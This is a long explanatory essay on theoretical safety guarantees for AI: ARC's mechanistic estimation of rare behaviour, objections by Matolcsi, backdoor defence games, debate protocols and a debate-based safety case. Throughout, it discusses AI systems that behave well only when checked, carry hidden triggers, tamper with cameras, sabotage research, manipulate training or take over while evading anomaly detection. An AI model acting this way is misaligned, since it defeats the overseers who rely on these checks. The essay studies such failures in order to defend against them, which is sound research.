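Some of the networks that fit a set of data will always be misaligned, like the human simulator in SmartVault. But developers deploy the network their training run produces, so perhaps a guarantee needs to cover only that one.

A training algorithm T takes data D and a random seed s, which determines things like the starting weights and the order of the examples, and returns a network T(D, s). The guarantee would be

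Pr over s [T(D, s) has the fault] ≤ δ.

A thoroughly deceptive network that fits D perfectly is not a counterexample if T almost never produces it. This form also has an advantage over a prior on worlds, which someone has to choose and others can reject, because the probability on the left is a definite number once developers have fixed the code and the data, even if nobody can calculate it. Neither the no-free-lunch theorems nor the impossibility proof by Friedl and colleagues rules out such a guarantee, because T has an inductive bias.

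The guarantee is narrow, however. A new optimiser or another month of data changes T or D, so δ has to be worked out again. The probability is also taken over training runs. If a company trains one model and runs a million copies of it, all the copies come from the same run, so δ = 1% means a 1% chance that all million have the fault.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, wants a theory that could support guarantees like this. Its agenda, *Learning Theory*, traces a model's inductive biases to factors including the optimiser, the architecture, the order of the data and tokenisation. AISI therefore wants to steer training while it happens. If researchers could forecast that a certain learning-rate schedule makes a model more likely to behave harmfully, they could change the schedule before spending the money or causing harm.

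The agenda treats a training run much as physicists treat a gas. A network has billions of parameters, but a few coarse quantities might be enough to predict the result of training. Networks with identical architectures can turn out quite differently, some memorising their data and others generalising. AISI asks which quantities distinguish these outcomes, whether developers can track them with little compute, and whether a brief intervention at the right moment can change the outcome. It also asks for an upper limit on how fast further training erodes a model's safety constraints.

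Some other safety proposals depend on the answers. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. The proofs that honesty wins describe an equilibrium of that game, so they apply only if training gets close enough to it. So far, the agenda is mostly a list of questions and contains no bound on δ for any real model. The most developed attempt to get one comes from ARC, whose work AISI helps to fund.

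### Estimating behaviour from the weights

Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes how ARC hopes to align a powerful AI:

1. Watch the training and detect structure as it enters the weights.
2. Turn that structure into advice for an algorithm that estimates the model's behaviour from its weights.
3. Use the algorithm, with a description of the inputs the model will receive, to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe.
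4. Train the model to make this estimate smaller.

Running a model on many inputs and counting the catastrophes can miss failures that those inputs don't trigger. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A random sample of today's inputs would probably contain nothing that makes this model misbehave.

Knowing a model's structure can make the probability of rare events much easier to estimate. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. If each condition holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Random sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to find one catastrophe, but about three million runs are enough to estimate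 the probability of each condition separately.

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it comes from reasoning about how the model works rather than from a sample of its outputs. ARC has no formal definition of the term, but its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Under this rule, low loss on 100 random inputs is no reason to conclude that a model's average loss is low. The rule also applies to parts of the model, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, the estimator may not assume that they are correlated in general.

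Winer illustrates the rule with a problem from number theory. The Liouville function λ depends on how many prime factors a number has. Its value is +1 when the count is even and −1 when it is odd. Repeated factors count separately, so λ(12) = −1, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The task is to estimate the average of λ over all the numbers up to 2³⁰, which is about a billion. Someone who checks m of them at random can form two estimates:

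sampling: (1/m) × (sum of the values checked)

mechanistic: (1/2³⁰) × (sum of the values checked)

The mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated, so its initial estimate is zero. Each value it checks replaces one estimate of zero with a known +1 or −1 and doesn't change its estimates of the other values.

Suppose 520 of 1,000 checked values are +1 and 480 are −1, so their sum is 40. The sampling estimate is 0.04 and the mechanistic estimate is about 0.00000004. If λ behaves like a coin toss, the true average is typically about 0.00003 from zero, while an estimate from 1,000 samples is typically off by about 0.03, so the mechanistic estimate is about a thousand times more accurate.

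That depends on the two assumptions. Mathematicians had already proved the first when Winer wrote in June 2026. He described the second as unproved, but said that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis implies only that the average is nearly as close to zero as it would be for coin tosses, but that is close enough for this estimate. In general, such assumptions can be badly wrong. ARC claims that when they are, some argument explains why, and that someone can give the estimator this argument as advice.

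The rule would be far too strict for most of science, where people routinely generalise from samples. It makes more sense for a model that may have learned to look good whenever people are checking, because how such a model behaves when checked doesn't reveal how it behaves otherwise. Winer doesn't apply the rule to the data. Counting is the only way to find out how often users ask for homework help, and it is safe because nothing has optimised users' habits to fool anyone.

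### The matching sampling principle

A mechanistic estimate is useful only if it is accurate and can be computed in a reasonable time, and ARC compares it with sampling on both counts. Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that mechanistic estimators can always do at least as well. Each architecture should have an estimator that works for every network of that architecture, whatever its weights, when given a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation should be at most about as long as the network itself, and the estimator should use it to match the accuracy of 1/ε² runs in about the time those runs would take.

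This is too easy to satisfy as it stands, since the explanation could state the answer. ARC therefore requires the estimator to answer a randomly chosen question about the network, using an explanation that doesn't depend on the question. There are far too many possible questions for the explanation to list the answers, so it has to describe how the network works. The explanation need not make sense to people, and ARC expects explanations to be about as large and incomprehensible as the networks themselves.

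An example shows why the principle might hold. A circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple argument gives an estimate of 0.5 for its average output, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. Over 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, a gap that large can't be an accident, so something about the circuit must explain it. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Given that explanation, the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512, it assumes the rest average 0.5 and still does slightly better than sampling.

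The belief that such gaps always have an explanation is the no-coincidence principle, a name ARC takes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes a formal version for a restricted setting. One of its examples is Chebyshev's bias, the fact that primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a sense, more common than those that leave remainder 1. Mathematicians have an informal argument for why this apparently outrageous coincidence should occur. If the principle holds for neural networks, a network whose behaviour is far from the estimator's prediction for random weights must contain some structure that explains the difference.

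A developer can use an explanation only if they can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". Under this version, every training algorithm T should have an explaining algorithm E that sees the same random seed, takes about as long as T, and produces the explanation while T produces the network. The estimate has to be accurate on average over the randomness of training, so the guarantee covers the networks T tends to produce. If E takes as long as T, the total compute doubles, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

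This version would bound δ. If the estimated chance of catastrophe has a root-mean-square error of 1 in 100,000 over training runs, then by Chebyshev's inequality it is off by more than 1 in 10,000 in at most 1% of runs. A developer who deploys only models with estimates near zero would therefore have at most a 1% chance of deploying one whose true rate is much above 1 in 10,000. But if the developer also trains the model against the estimate, this changes the training process, and the estimate has to be accurate for the new process too.

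### Passing cumulants through a network

ARC has made the most progress with multilayer perceptrons, which are among the simplest neural networks. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a particular network with random weights when its inputs are independent draws from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean 0 and variance 1.

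For a single neuron, we can calculate the average output without running the neuron on any input. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 0.6 times one input plus 0.8 times another, and the inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Their weighted sum is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The average of ReLU over that distribution is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.

Deeper layers are harder because the output of a ReLU is not Gaussian. But the next layer adds up many such outputs, and a sum of many weakly related terms is nearly Gaussian. The approximation improves as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues track the remaining discrepancy with cumulants, which are summary statistics of a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and above are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure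 how far a distribution departs from one.

The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K:

1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has variance 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
2. At each weight matrix, it works out the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the terms. This step adds no error.
3. At each ReLU, it replaces the function with the first few terms of a series of polynomials and uses them to approximate the new cumulants.
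4. At the end, it returns the mean of the output.

In the third step, terms in which the same neuron appears more than once need a more precise approximation, because a neuron's own variance doesn't shrink as the layers get wider, while the covariance between two different neurons does. When Wu and colleagues left out this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling with width.

With the corrections, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width. For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the best version needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. In networks of width 256, the advantage over sampling was a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once K reached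 4.

The results on rare events bear more directly on catastrophes. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the network so that its average output equaled the probability of exceeding a threshold. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any probability below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's error was still under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

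These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's code often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised it for the hardware. Depth is a more serious limitation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with the ratio of depth to width, and they don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling in very deep networks. In 2026 ARC opened a public contest to improve the estimates, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The first phase used networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep, and one entrant found that the published method does worse than sampling at that size. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the second phase used networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep, which makes the ratio of depth to width eight times smaller.

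The theorem applies to networks with random weights, which are the output of a training process with zero steps. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the advice each time training changes the weights, so that the estimate stays accurate throughout training. ARC expects this to be much harder. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect this is because the estimates are reliable only for random weights, and the network's weights were no longer random once training began.

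### Why ARC watches training

Training can make particular high-order cumulants large, and an algorithm that tracks only low-order cumulants will miss them. ARC encountered this problem in networks with one wide hidden layer, where only the second layer of weights is trained. For badly chosen weights, the low-order cumulants may not be the largest. ARC partly solves this by giving the algorithm certain summaries of the network as advice, and it believes an algorithm could learn these summaries alongside training.

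There is a general reason to doubt that one can always extract the advice from the finished network. Winer writes that most cryptographers believe someone can scramble any program so thoroughly that an observer with realistic computing power learns nothing from the code beyond what the program does on each input. A neural network is a program, so if someone scrambled its weights in this way, analysing them would be no better than running the network, and no method of analysis could cover every possible network.

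ARC proposes to observe training and record each new structure as it forms in the network. The guarantee then has to cover only weights produced by a process that someone observed from the start, rather than all possible weights. Winer describes this as turning worst-case problems into average-case ones. For example, 900 heads in a thousand coin tosses would be extremely unusual for a fair coin but ordinary for one that lands heads 90% of the time. Similarly, trained weights are extremely unusual as a draw from the random starting distribution but may be typical of some more structured distribution. If the advice describes that distribution, the estimator can treat the weights as an average case of it.

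Such a description can be very short. In principle, the rules of some board games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine everything about AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without a training set. But recovering the network from that description means repeating the whole training run. Winer suggests that useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run.

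Observing training also reveals facts that nobody could demonstrate afterwards. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps the one with the most extreme average output. The explaining algorithm can detect this and flag the network as atypical, but the weights contain no short proof that it is. ARC accepts that the estimator will have to accept such flags without proof.

This approach is far from working. Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". Another problem is that companies often build new models by further training an old base model, and if nobody watched the original training, the advice for it doesn't exist. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, thought that ARC regarded this as possibly fatal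 to its plans, and that ARC might have to ask a company to train a new model from scratch.

### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

Matolcsi left because he had become very sceptical of the agenda, and in 2025 he published three posts about its obstacles. ARC recommends them to readers who want to understand the objections.

He worried most about facts that a model simply picks up from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama", and the explanation lies in American history rather than inside the model, so ARC's method has to treat the pattern as a brute fact. But if the method can treat any pattern this way, it could do the same with "the model behaves nicely whenever we ask it to", and then it provides no protection against deception.

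A search for the best explanation can also fail in the opposite way, by explaining too much. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity accounts for both. The search could then use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the facts that matter for safety. Explanations that appeal to goals also cause trouble. It is reasonable to explain full supermarket shelves by saying that competent people have the job of filling them. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the camera footage equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

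Mark Xu of ARC replied that ordinary training already solves the same problem. Reducing the loss somehow determines which facts a network memorises and which it derives from something deeper, without anyone specifying this. He argued that a search for explanations run in parallel with training might sort facts the same way, and that it wouldn't treat deception as a brute fact because the network doesn't. Matolcsi objected that training favours learning whatever improves performance, but an explanation of scheming may not improve performance, and the search would still have to find it while ignoring countless other irrelevant details. I don't think Xu's analogy answers this objection.

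Jacob Hilton, also of ARC, defended the smaller goal of developing a formal framework for such explanations that works convincingly on neural networks. He expected the framework to be useful for something even if the larger plan changed. After further discussion, he agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic application to alignment can avoid the question of brute facts, because any model worth worrying about has learned from real data.

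Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and replied that the plan had changed. ARC now wants to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation, and to accept brute facts only about where the data come from. It would then need to explain, for example, how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of beating a given opponent. Among facts about the data, the method would favor simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learner that favors simple facts wouldn't adopt it. This answer is better than Xu's because it specifies where brute facts are allowed. Christiano acknowledges that it also makes the first part of the job much larger.

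Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) criticises ARC's plan to use its explanations to raise an alarm whenever a model's output looks good for an unusual reason. In SmartVault, the cameras normally show a diamond because the diamond is there, and the alarm should sound if they show one because of tampering. But if a thief attacks with tiny robots and the AI defends the diamond with tiny robots of its own, that is also an unusual reason for the diamond to be on camera. Matolcsi doubts that any rule can flag the tampering but not the AI's defence. A scheming AI poses the reverse problem. It behaved well in training because that helped it gain power, and when it betrays people it does so for the same reason, so the alarm doesn't sound.

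ARC's idea for telling the cases apart was to remove half the steps of the AI's plan and check whether the cameras still show the same thing. With half of an honest plan, the diamond may be stolen, but the cameras will all show the same thing. With half of a tampering plan, one camera may show a diamond and another an empty pedestal. The test fails if a thief tampers with the cameras, because an honest AI that defends only half of them also leaves them showing different things. ARC had no solution to this, and by June 2026 Winer reported that anomaly detection had mostly been set aside because nobody had managed to state it as a precise conjecture.

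Christiano's current approach estimates the probabilities of outcomes without giving reasons for them. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC* (2026), he explains that an estimator would never report that a chess program has stopped trying to win, but its estimate of the program's chances of winning would drop. Likewise, the estimated chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong should jump when a model starts trying to take over. This would miss a takeover so complete that an investigation would find nothing, and he calls the approach "far from bulletproof".

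Matolcsi's remaining objection concerns estimates of very small probabilities, which Hilton agreed might get "lost in the noise". If an estimate is typically off by one in a million, we can't use it to tell a model that causes a catastrophe once in a billion uses from one that never does. Wu and colleagues' results on rare events are encouraging, but only for networks with random weights. ARC also can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. Christiano says that explaining the networks in AlgZoo, a collection of very small models, would be a huge milestone.

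In 2025 Matolcsi put the chance that the full plan works at about 0%, and understood his former colleagues to put it at 10–20%. Christiano now gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but puts the chance that finding the explanation of a behaviour is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training at under 50%. He presents the work as a backup in case existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and gives that breakdown a 20–30% chance. If ARC's bet is wrong, he thinks there is a significant chance that its researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months.

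## Guarantees against adversaries of limited power

ARC's estimates depend on detailed knowledge of one network, but cryptographers get guarantees while knowing almost nothing about their opponents. They state what an opponent can do, such as read every message and run a computer for a realistic length of time, then prove that no opponent within those limits succeeds. The guarantee covers everything such an opponent might try, including attacks nobody has thought of.

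### How a proof covers unknown attacks

An encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979 shows how a guarantee can hold against adversaries of limited power. The receiver picks two large secret primes and publishes their product N. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it and sends the remainder after division by N. The receiver uses the primes to take the square root.

Suppose an eavesdropper has a machine that takes these square roots without the primes. We can use it to factor N without knowing how it works. We pick a random number r, square it and give the machine the remainder. That remainder normally has four square roots, and nothing about it shows which one we started from. So half the time the machine returns a root other than r and N − r, and the difference between that root and r then shares a factor with N. For example, if N = 77 and r = 10, the remainder is 23. The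 machine might return 45, whose square also leaves 23. The difference is 35, and the largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7, one of the secret primes.

Any fast way to read the messages would therefore give a fast way to factor N, so if factoring is hard, no such attack exists. But the proof covers only an opponent who just listens. An opponent who can get the receiver to decrypt numbers of the opponent's choice can use the receiver in place of the machine and follow the same steps to find the prime factors of N.

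Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, even though usually nobody does. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* explains that a method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works in every milder situation, while one designed for mild situations may fail in worse ones. An alignment guarantee of this kind would be very attractive because it would need no prior over worlds and no theory of training. It would hold for any system within the stated limits, whatever that system was trying to do.

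ARC studied a game of this sort in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). An attacker changes a function so that it behaves differently on one input, the trigger, and the same almost everywhere else. A defender then tries to detect the trigger when the function receives it. A class of functions is defendable if the defender succeeds with high enough probability. Defence is possible because the attacker is limited to strategies that work for a randomly chosen trigger.

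If neither side has a limit on computation, a class's VC dimension essentially determines whether the class is defendable. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which the class's functions can give every combination of yes and no answers, and it also determines whether a learner can learn the class from examples. When both sides have limited computation, every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, but the converse is false. For decision trees of moderate size, defending is strictly easier than learning. ARC has since shifted its focus to monitoring the training process.

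### Debate between perfect players

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. The debaters defend opposite answers, and a person judges. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One debater wrote the code, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first debater traces through the function, the second disputes one call to a library, and eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is installed. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

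The original theorem treats the judge as a computer whose running time can grow only as some power of the question's size. Such a judge may be unable to work out which side wins a long board game with perfect play. But if one debater says that White wins and the other denies it, they can play the game out, and the judge only has to check the moves and the final position. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, write the general pattern like this. The right answer to question x is y exactly when

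∃c₁ ∀c₂ ∃c₃ … ∀c₂ₙ : v(x, y, c₁, …, c₂ₙ) = true,

where the debaters take turns to supply the arguments c₁, c₂ and so on, and v is the judge's verdict. In words, the first debater has an opening argument such that, whatever the reply, there is a further argument, and so on until the judge agrees. So the debater defending y has a winning strategy if and only if y is correct. If the number of turns can grow as a power of the question's size, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A version with cross-examination covers a class that is probably larger still.

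This guarantee limits the debaters to arguing but assumes they have unlimited computing power. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) makes the same assumption when it analyzes how rarely debaters need to consult the judge, and it lists the case of debaters with limited computing power as an open problem. Real debaters can't play perfectly, and a dishonest one can exploit that.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

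Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She splits the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Bob has to choose an interval to challenge. Alice splits that interval into ten smaller ones, and so on.

A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, so both debaters know that one of the ten claims is false. But finding which one requires factoring the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Bob can only guess, and he has to guess correctly at every level. With six levels of ten claims, he would catch Alice about once in a million debates.

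Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after such arguments appeared in debate experiments. An earlier remedy, doubly-efficient debate, requires the debater to write out the whole argument in a form that people can check. Limited debaters can then win honestly, but debate was meant to avoid producing the whole argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues remove Bob's obligation to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still breaks the problem down, but Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. The protocol works like this:

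1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward if a random answer drawn with Bob's probability matches hers.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the question into q subclaims, whose answers determine the answer to the question by an agreed rule.
3. Bob gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims.
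4. The protocol draws one combination from Bob's probabilities, applies the rule and subtracts Bob's earlier probability from the result. Alice gains if the difference has the sign she predicted and loses if it has the opposite sign.
5. Alice chooses the subclaim to debate next, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. At the bottom level, human judgment replaces the random draw. Whatever Alice gains in total, Bob loses.

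In the prime number example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. She can profit on average only if she knows more than Bob about which claim is false.

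An honest Alice needs protection too, since Bob could cast doubt on a good argument by doubting every part of it a little. The theorem therefore requires decompositions to be ρ-stable, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the whole question is wrong with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of the studies of a drug have positive results, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to change the majority, so ρ = 4. If a conclusion depends on 100 steps all being correct, ρ = 100. Arguments from many pieces of evidence can be stable, but long mathematical proofs usually are not. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level down, so that an honest Alice who catches Bob in a lie recovers everything she lost at the levels above.

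The theorem has two halves. If Alice can answer every subclaim in a ρ-stable decomposition of depth d, she can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does. And for every strategy Alice might use, honest or not, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is an error that Bob can reduce by computing more. The second half doesn't require stability. If Alice knows the right answer but has only an unstable argument for it, she may lose, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

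From this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive a guarantee for debaters trained to an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds almost optimally. Alice then answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly, provided that each condition on the decomposition fails for at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of them. With ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and three levels, Alice is right more than 95% of the time, but only if each condition fails for at most one question in 25,600.

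The theorem measures Bob's computing power relative to Alice's and doesn't assume that any particular problem is hard. Bob's strategy is a circuit that can consult Alice's at each step, and its size is on the order of q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η², where n is the length of the question. In the example, η has to be 1/25,600, so 1/η² alone is about 655 million. "Comparable effort" understates this bound, but it is only an upper bound, and the true requirement may be much smaller.

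The proof shows only that Bob's strategy exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the right answers at every step, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find an equally good strategy some other way. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so a dishonest Alice may still win on some of them. An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong, and three of the paper's authors later found and fixed the error.

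### A guarantee for every question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice now states which subclaims are true, and Bob first checks whether her argument is too sensitive to errors. If it is, she loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

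Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, and that the conclusion is true if most of the 99 do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding a false one. If she had said that 50 papers support it, a single error could change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol doesn't allow such arguments.

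If Alice's answer is wrong, then with d levels she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever strategy she uses. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64. An honest Alice with a suitable decomposition never loses, so one loss exposes a dishonest one, and 300 repetitions catch her with about 99% probability. Checking every paper at every level would take 99³, or about 970,000, judgments. The result holds for each question separately, which improves on a guarantee that holds only on average. Bob also no longer has to estimate whether any subclaim is true.

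Li and colleagues also proved that any protocol that uses only people's verdicts, and nothing about how they reach them, needs on the order of ρᵈ judgments, so no such protocol can do much better. Further progress would need some other source of information, and it is hard to see what the equivalent of reading a program's source code would be for human judgment.

### What a debate safety case has to assume

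A theorem about a game is not enough to justify trusting an AI system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else AISI thinks a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Here the system is an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. It works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. The main worry is that the agent sabotages the research.

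The developers first train the agent through debate and keep training it while it is in use. They then argue that it has learned to debate well, that good debating means mostly correct answers, that this stays true in use, and that the remaining errors can't do serious harm. Each step needs assumptions:

| Assumption | Kind | Support in the sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play well | Mathematical | A proof for the chosen protocol |
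| Obfuscated arguments don't win, so one line of debate gives nearly the same answer as exploring all of them | Mathematical | A proof for the chosen protocol |
| Training can find good play in a reasonable time | Partly mathematical | Results for much simpler games |
| Small errors don't change the outcome (stability) | A mathematical condition that real questions may or may not meet | None yet |
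| Exploring every line of argument would lead to the truth | Partly mathematical | Theoretical arguments, with known objections |
| Training has converged | Empirical | Further training brings little improvement |
| The debaters don't avoid good strategies to keep training from reinforcing them | Empirical | No reliable method yet |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | Empirical | Trial debates |
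| The AI that stands in for the judges imitates them accurately | Empirical | Tests of its ability to deceive |
| Continued training keeps the error rate low in use | Empirical | Checks on how the training is set up |
| It takes many bad actions to cause serious harm | Empirical | Analysis of possible attacks |
| The system is not extremely superhuman | Empirical | Assumed |

The last step treats the agent as an adversary with a limited number of moves. Buhl and colleagues don't know which errors the judges will miss, so they assume that every error is as harmful as possible. Suppose debate keeps the error rate to 1% and the agent takes 500 actions before each reset. The agent then makes about five errors per run, which is tolerable if sabotage takes 50 errors and runs can't coordinate. The argument fails if one bad action can cause a catastrophe.

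Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong case this way. Since then, Li and colleagues have strengthened the mathematical part, but Lechner and colleagues have made two of the other assumptions look more doubtful. Lechner and colleagues model debaters who have to learn from verdicts how the judge decides. In some cases, two competing debaters never learn the right answers, although two cooperating debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

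Wrong verdicts can also multiply the debaters' mistakes. In ordinary online learning, if 1% of the labels are wrong, a good learner's error rate eventually settles at about 1%. But for any number m above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct debate problems in which a perfect judge would allow at most m mistakes in total, while k wrong verdicts cause on the order of mk mistakes. If m is 20, a judge who is wrong 1% of the time could leave the debaters wrong about something like a fifth of the questions. Wrong verdicts may do less damage in real debates than in these constructed examples, but a low rate of human error does not by itself guarantee that the debaters will be accurate.

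### When a hardness assumption fails

Rabin's proof shows that reading the messages is hard if factoring is hard, and nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Most guarantees in cryptography depend on an assumption of this kind, as do many theorems about the limits of algorithms. In late 2026, AI systems showed that some of these assumptions were false.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. The strong version, SETH, holds that when the conditions may be longer, no algorithm is much faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm whose running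 time is roughly 2 to the power n log log n / √log n. That exponent grows more slowly than n, so ETH is false. SETH is also false, because it implies ETH.

In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow explains what depended on the two hypotheses. One theorem states that if ETH is true, finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network of n points takes exponential time. Another states that if SETH is true, no algorithm can find two perpendicular vectors in a list of n much faster than by comparing all the pairs. Both theorems are still true, but their conditions are false, so they no longer give any reason to believe their conclusions, though the conclusions may still be true. The new algorithm also brings no improvement for some hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem.

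The result has had no practical effect on solving 3-SAT so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the faster of the paper's two algorithms tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. A security argument that assumes only that no one can solve the problem in practice could survive such a result, but one that derives its bound from ETH could not.

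The second failure affected systems in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies don't say which algorithms are weak, so outsiders can't tell which security proofs are undermined. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards for resisting quantum computers, which use different mathematics.

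The weaknesses have always existed, according to the statement. People had therefore relied for years on guarantees whose assumptions were false from the start, with no successful attack to reveal the error. An alignment guarantee that depends on a hardness assumption could fail in the same way, with no change in the system it covers.

Neither discovery undermines the debate theorems above, which don't assume ETH or the difficulty of any cryptographic problem. Factoring appears only in the example of an obfuscated argument. If factoring turned out to be easy, the honest debater could find the false claim.

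### Systems that may exceed any limit

A superhuman AI might exceed whatever limit a guarantee assumes. This objection is hard to dismiss because in 2026 AI systems found the algorithm that many experts had believed impossible. If a limit exists only because nobody has found a faster method, it is a poor assumption to make about a system that is better than people at finding one.

Some limits on computation are probably more durable. Lechner and colleagues argue that any physical computer obeys roughly the same limits on efficiency as the standard mathematical models, including quantum ones. Even a superhuman AI is therefore unlikely to solve the hardest cases of problems like 3-SAT quickly. They expect its advantage to come more from knowing facts about the world that people don't. This is plausible, but still a conjecture about algorithms.

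A guarantee is better without an absolute limit on the adversary's power. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can consult Alice's strategy, so he becomes more capable as she does. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the chance of catching a false answer does not depend on Alice's computing power. Bob only does a calculation and then makes a random choice, so perhaps an ordinary, trusted program could do his part, as long as people can check that each decomposition is valid.

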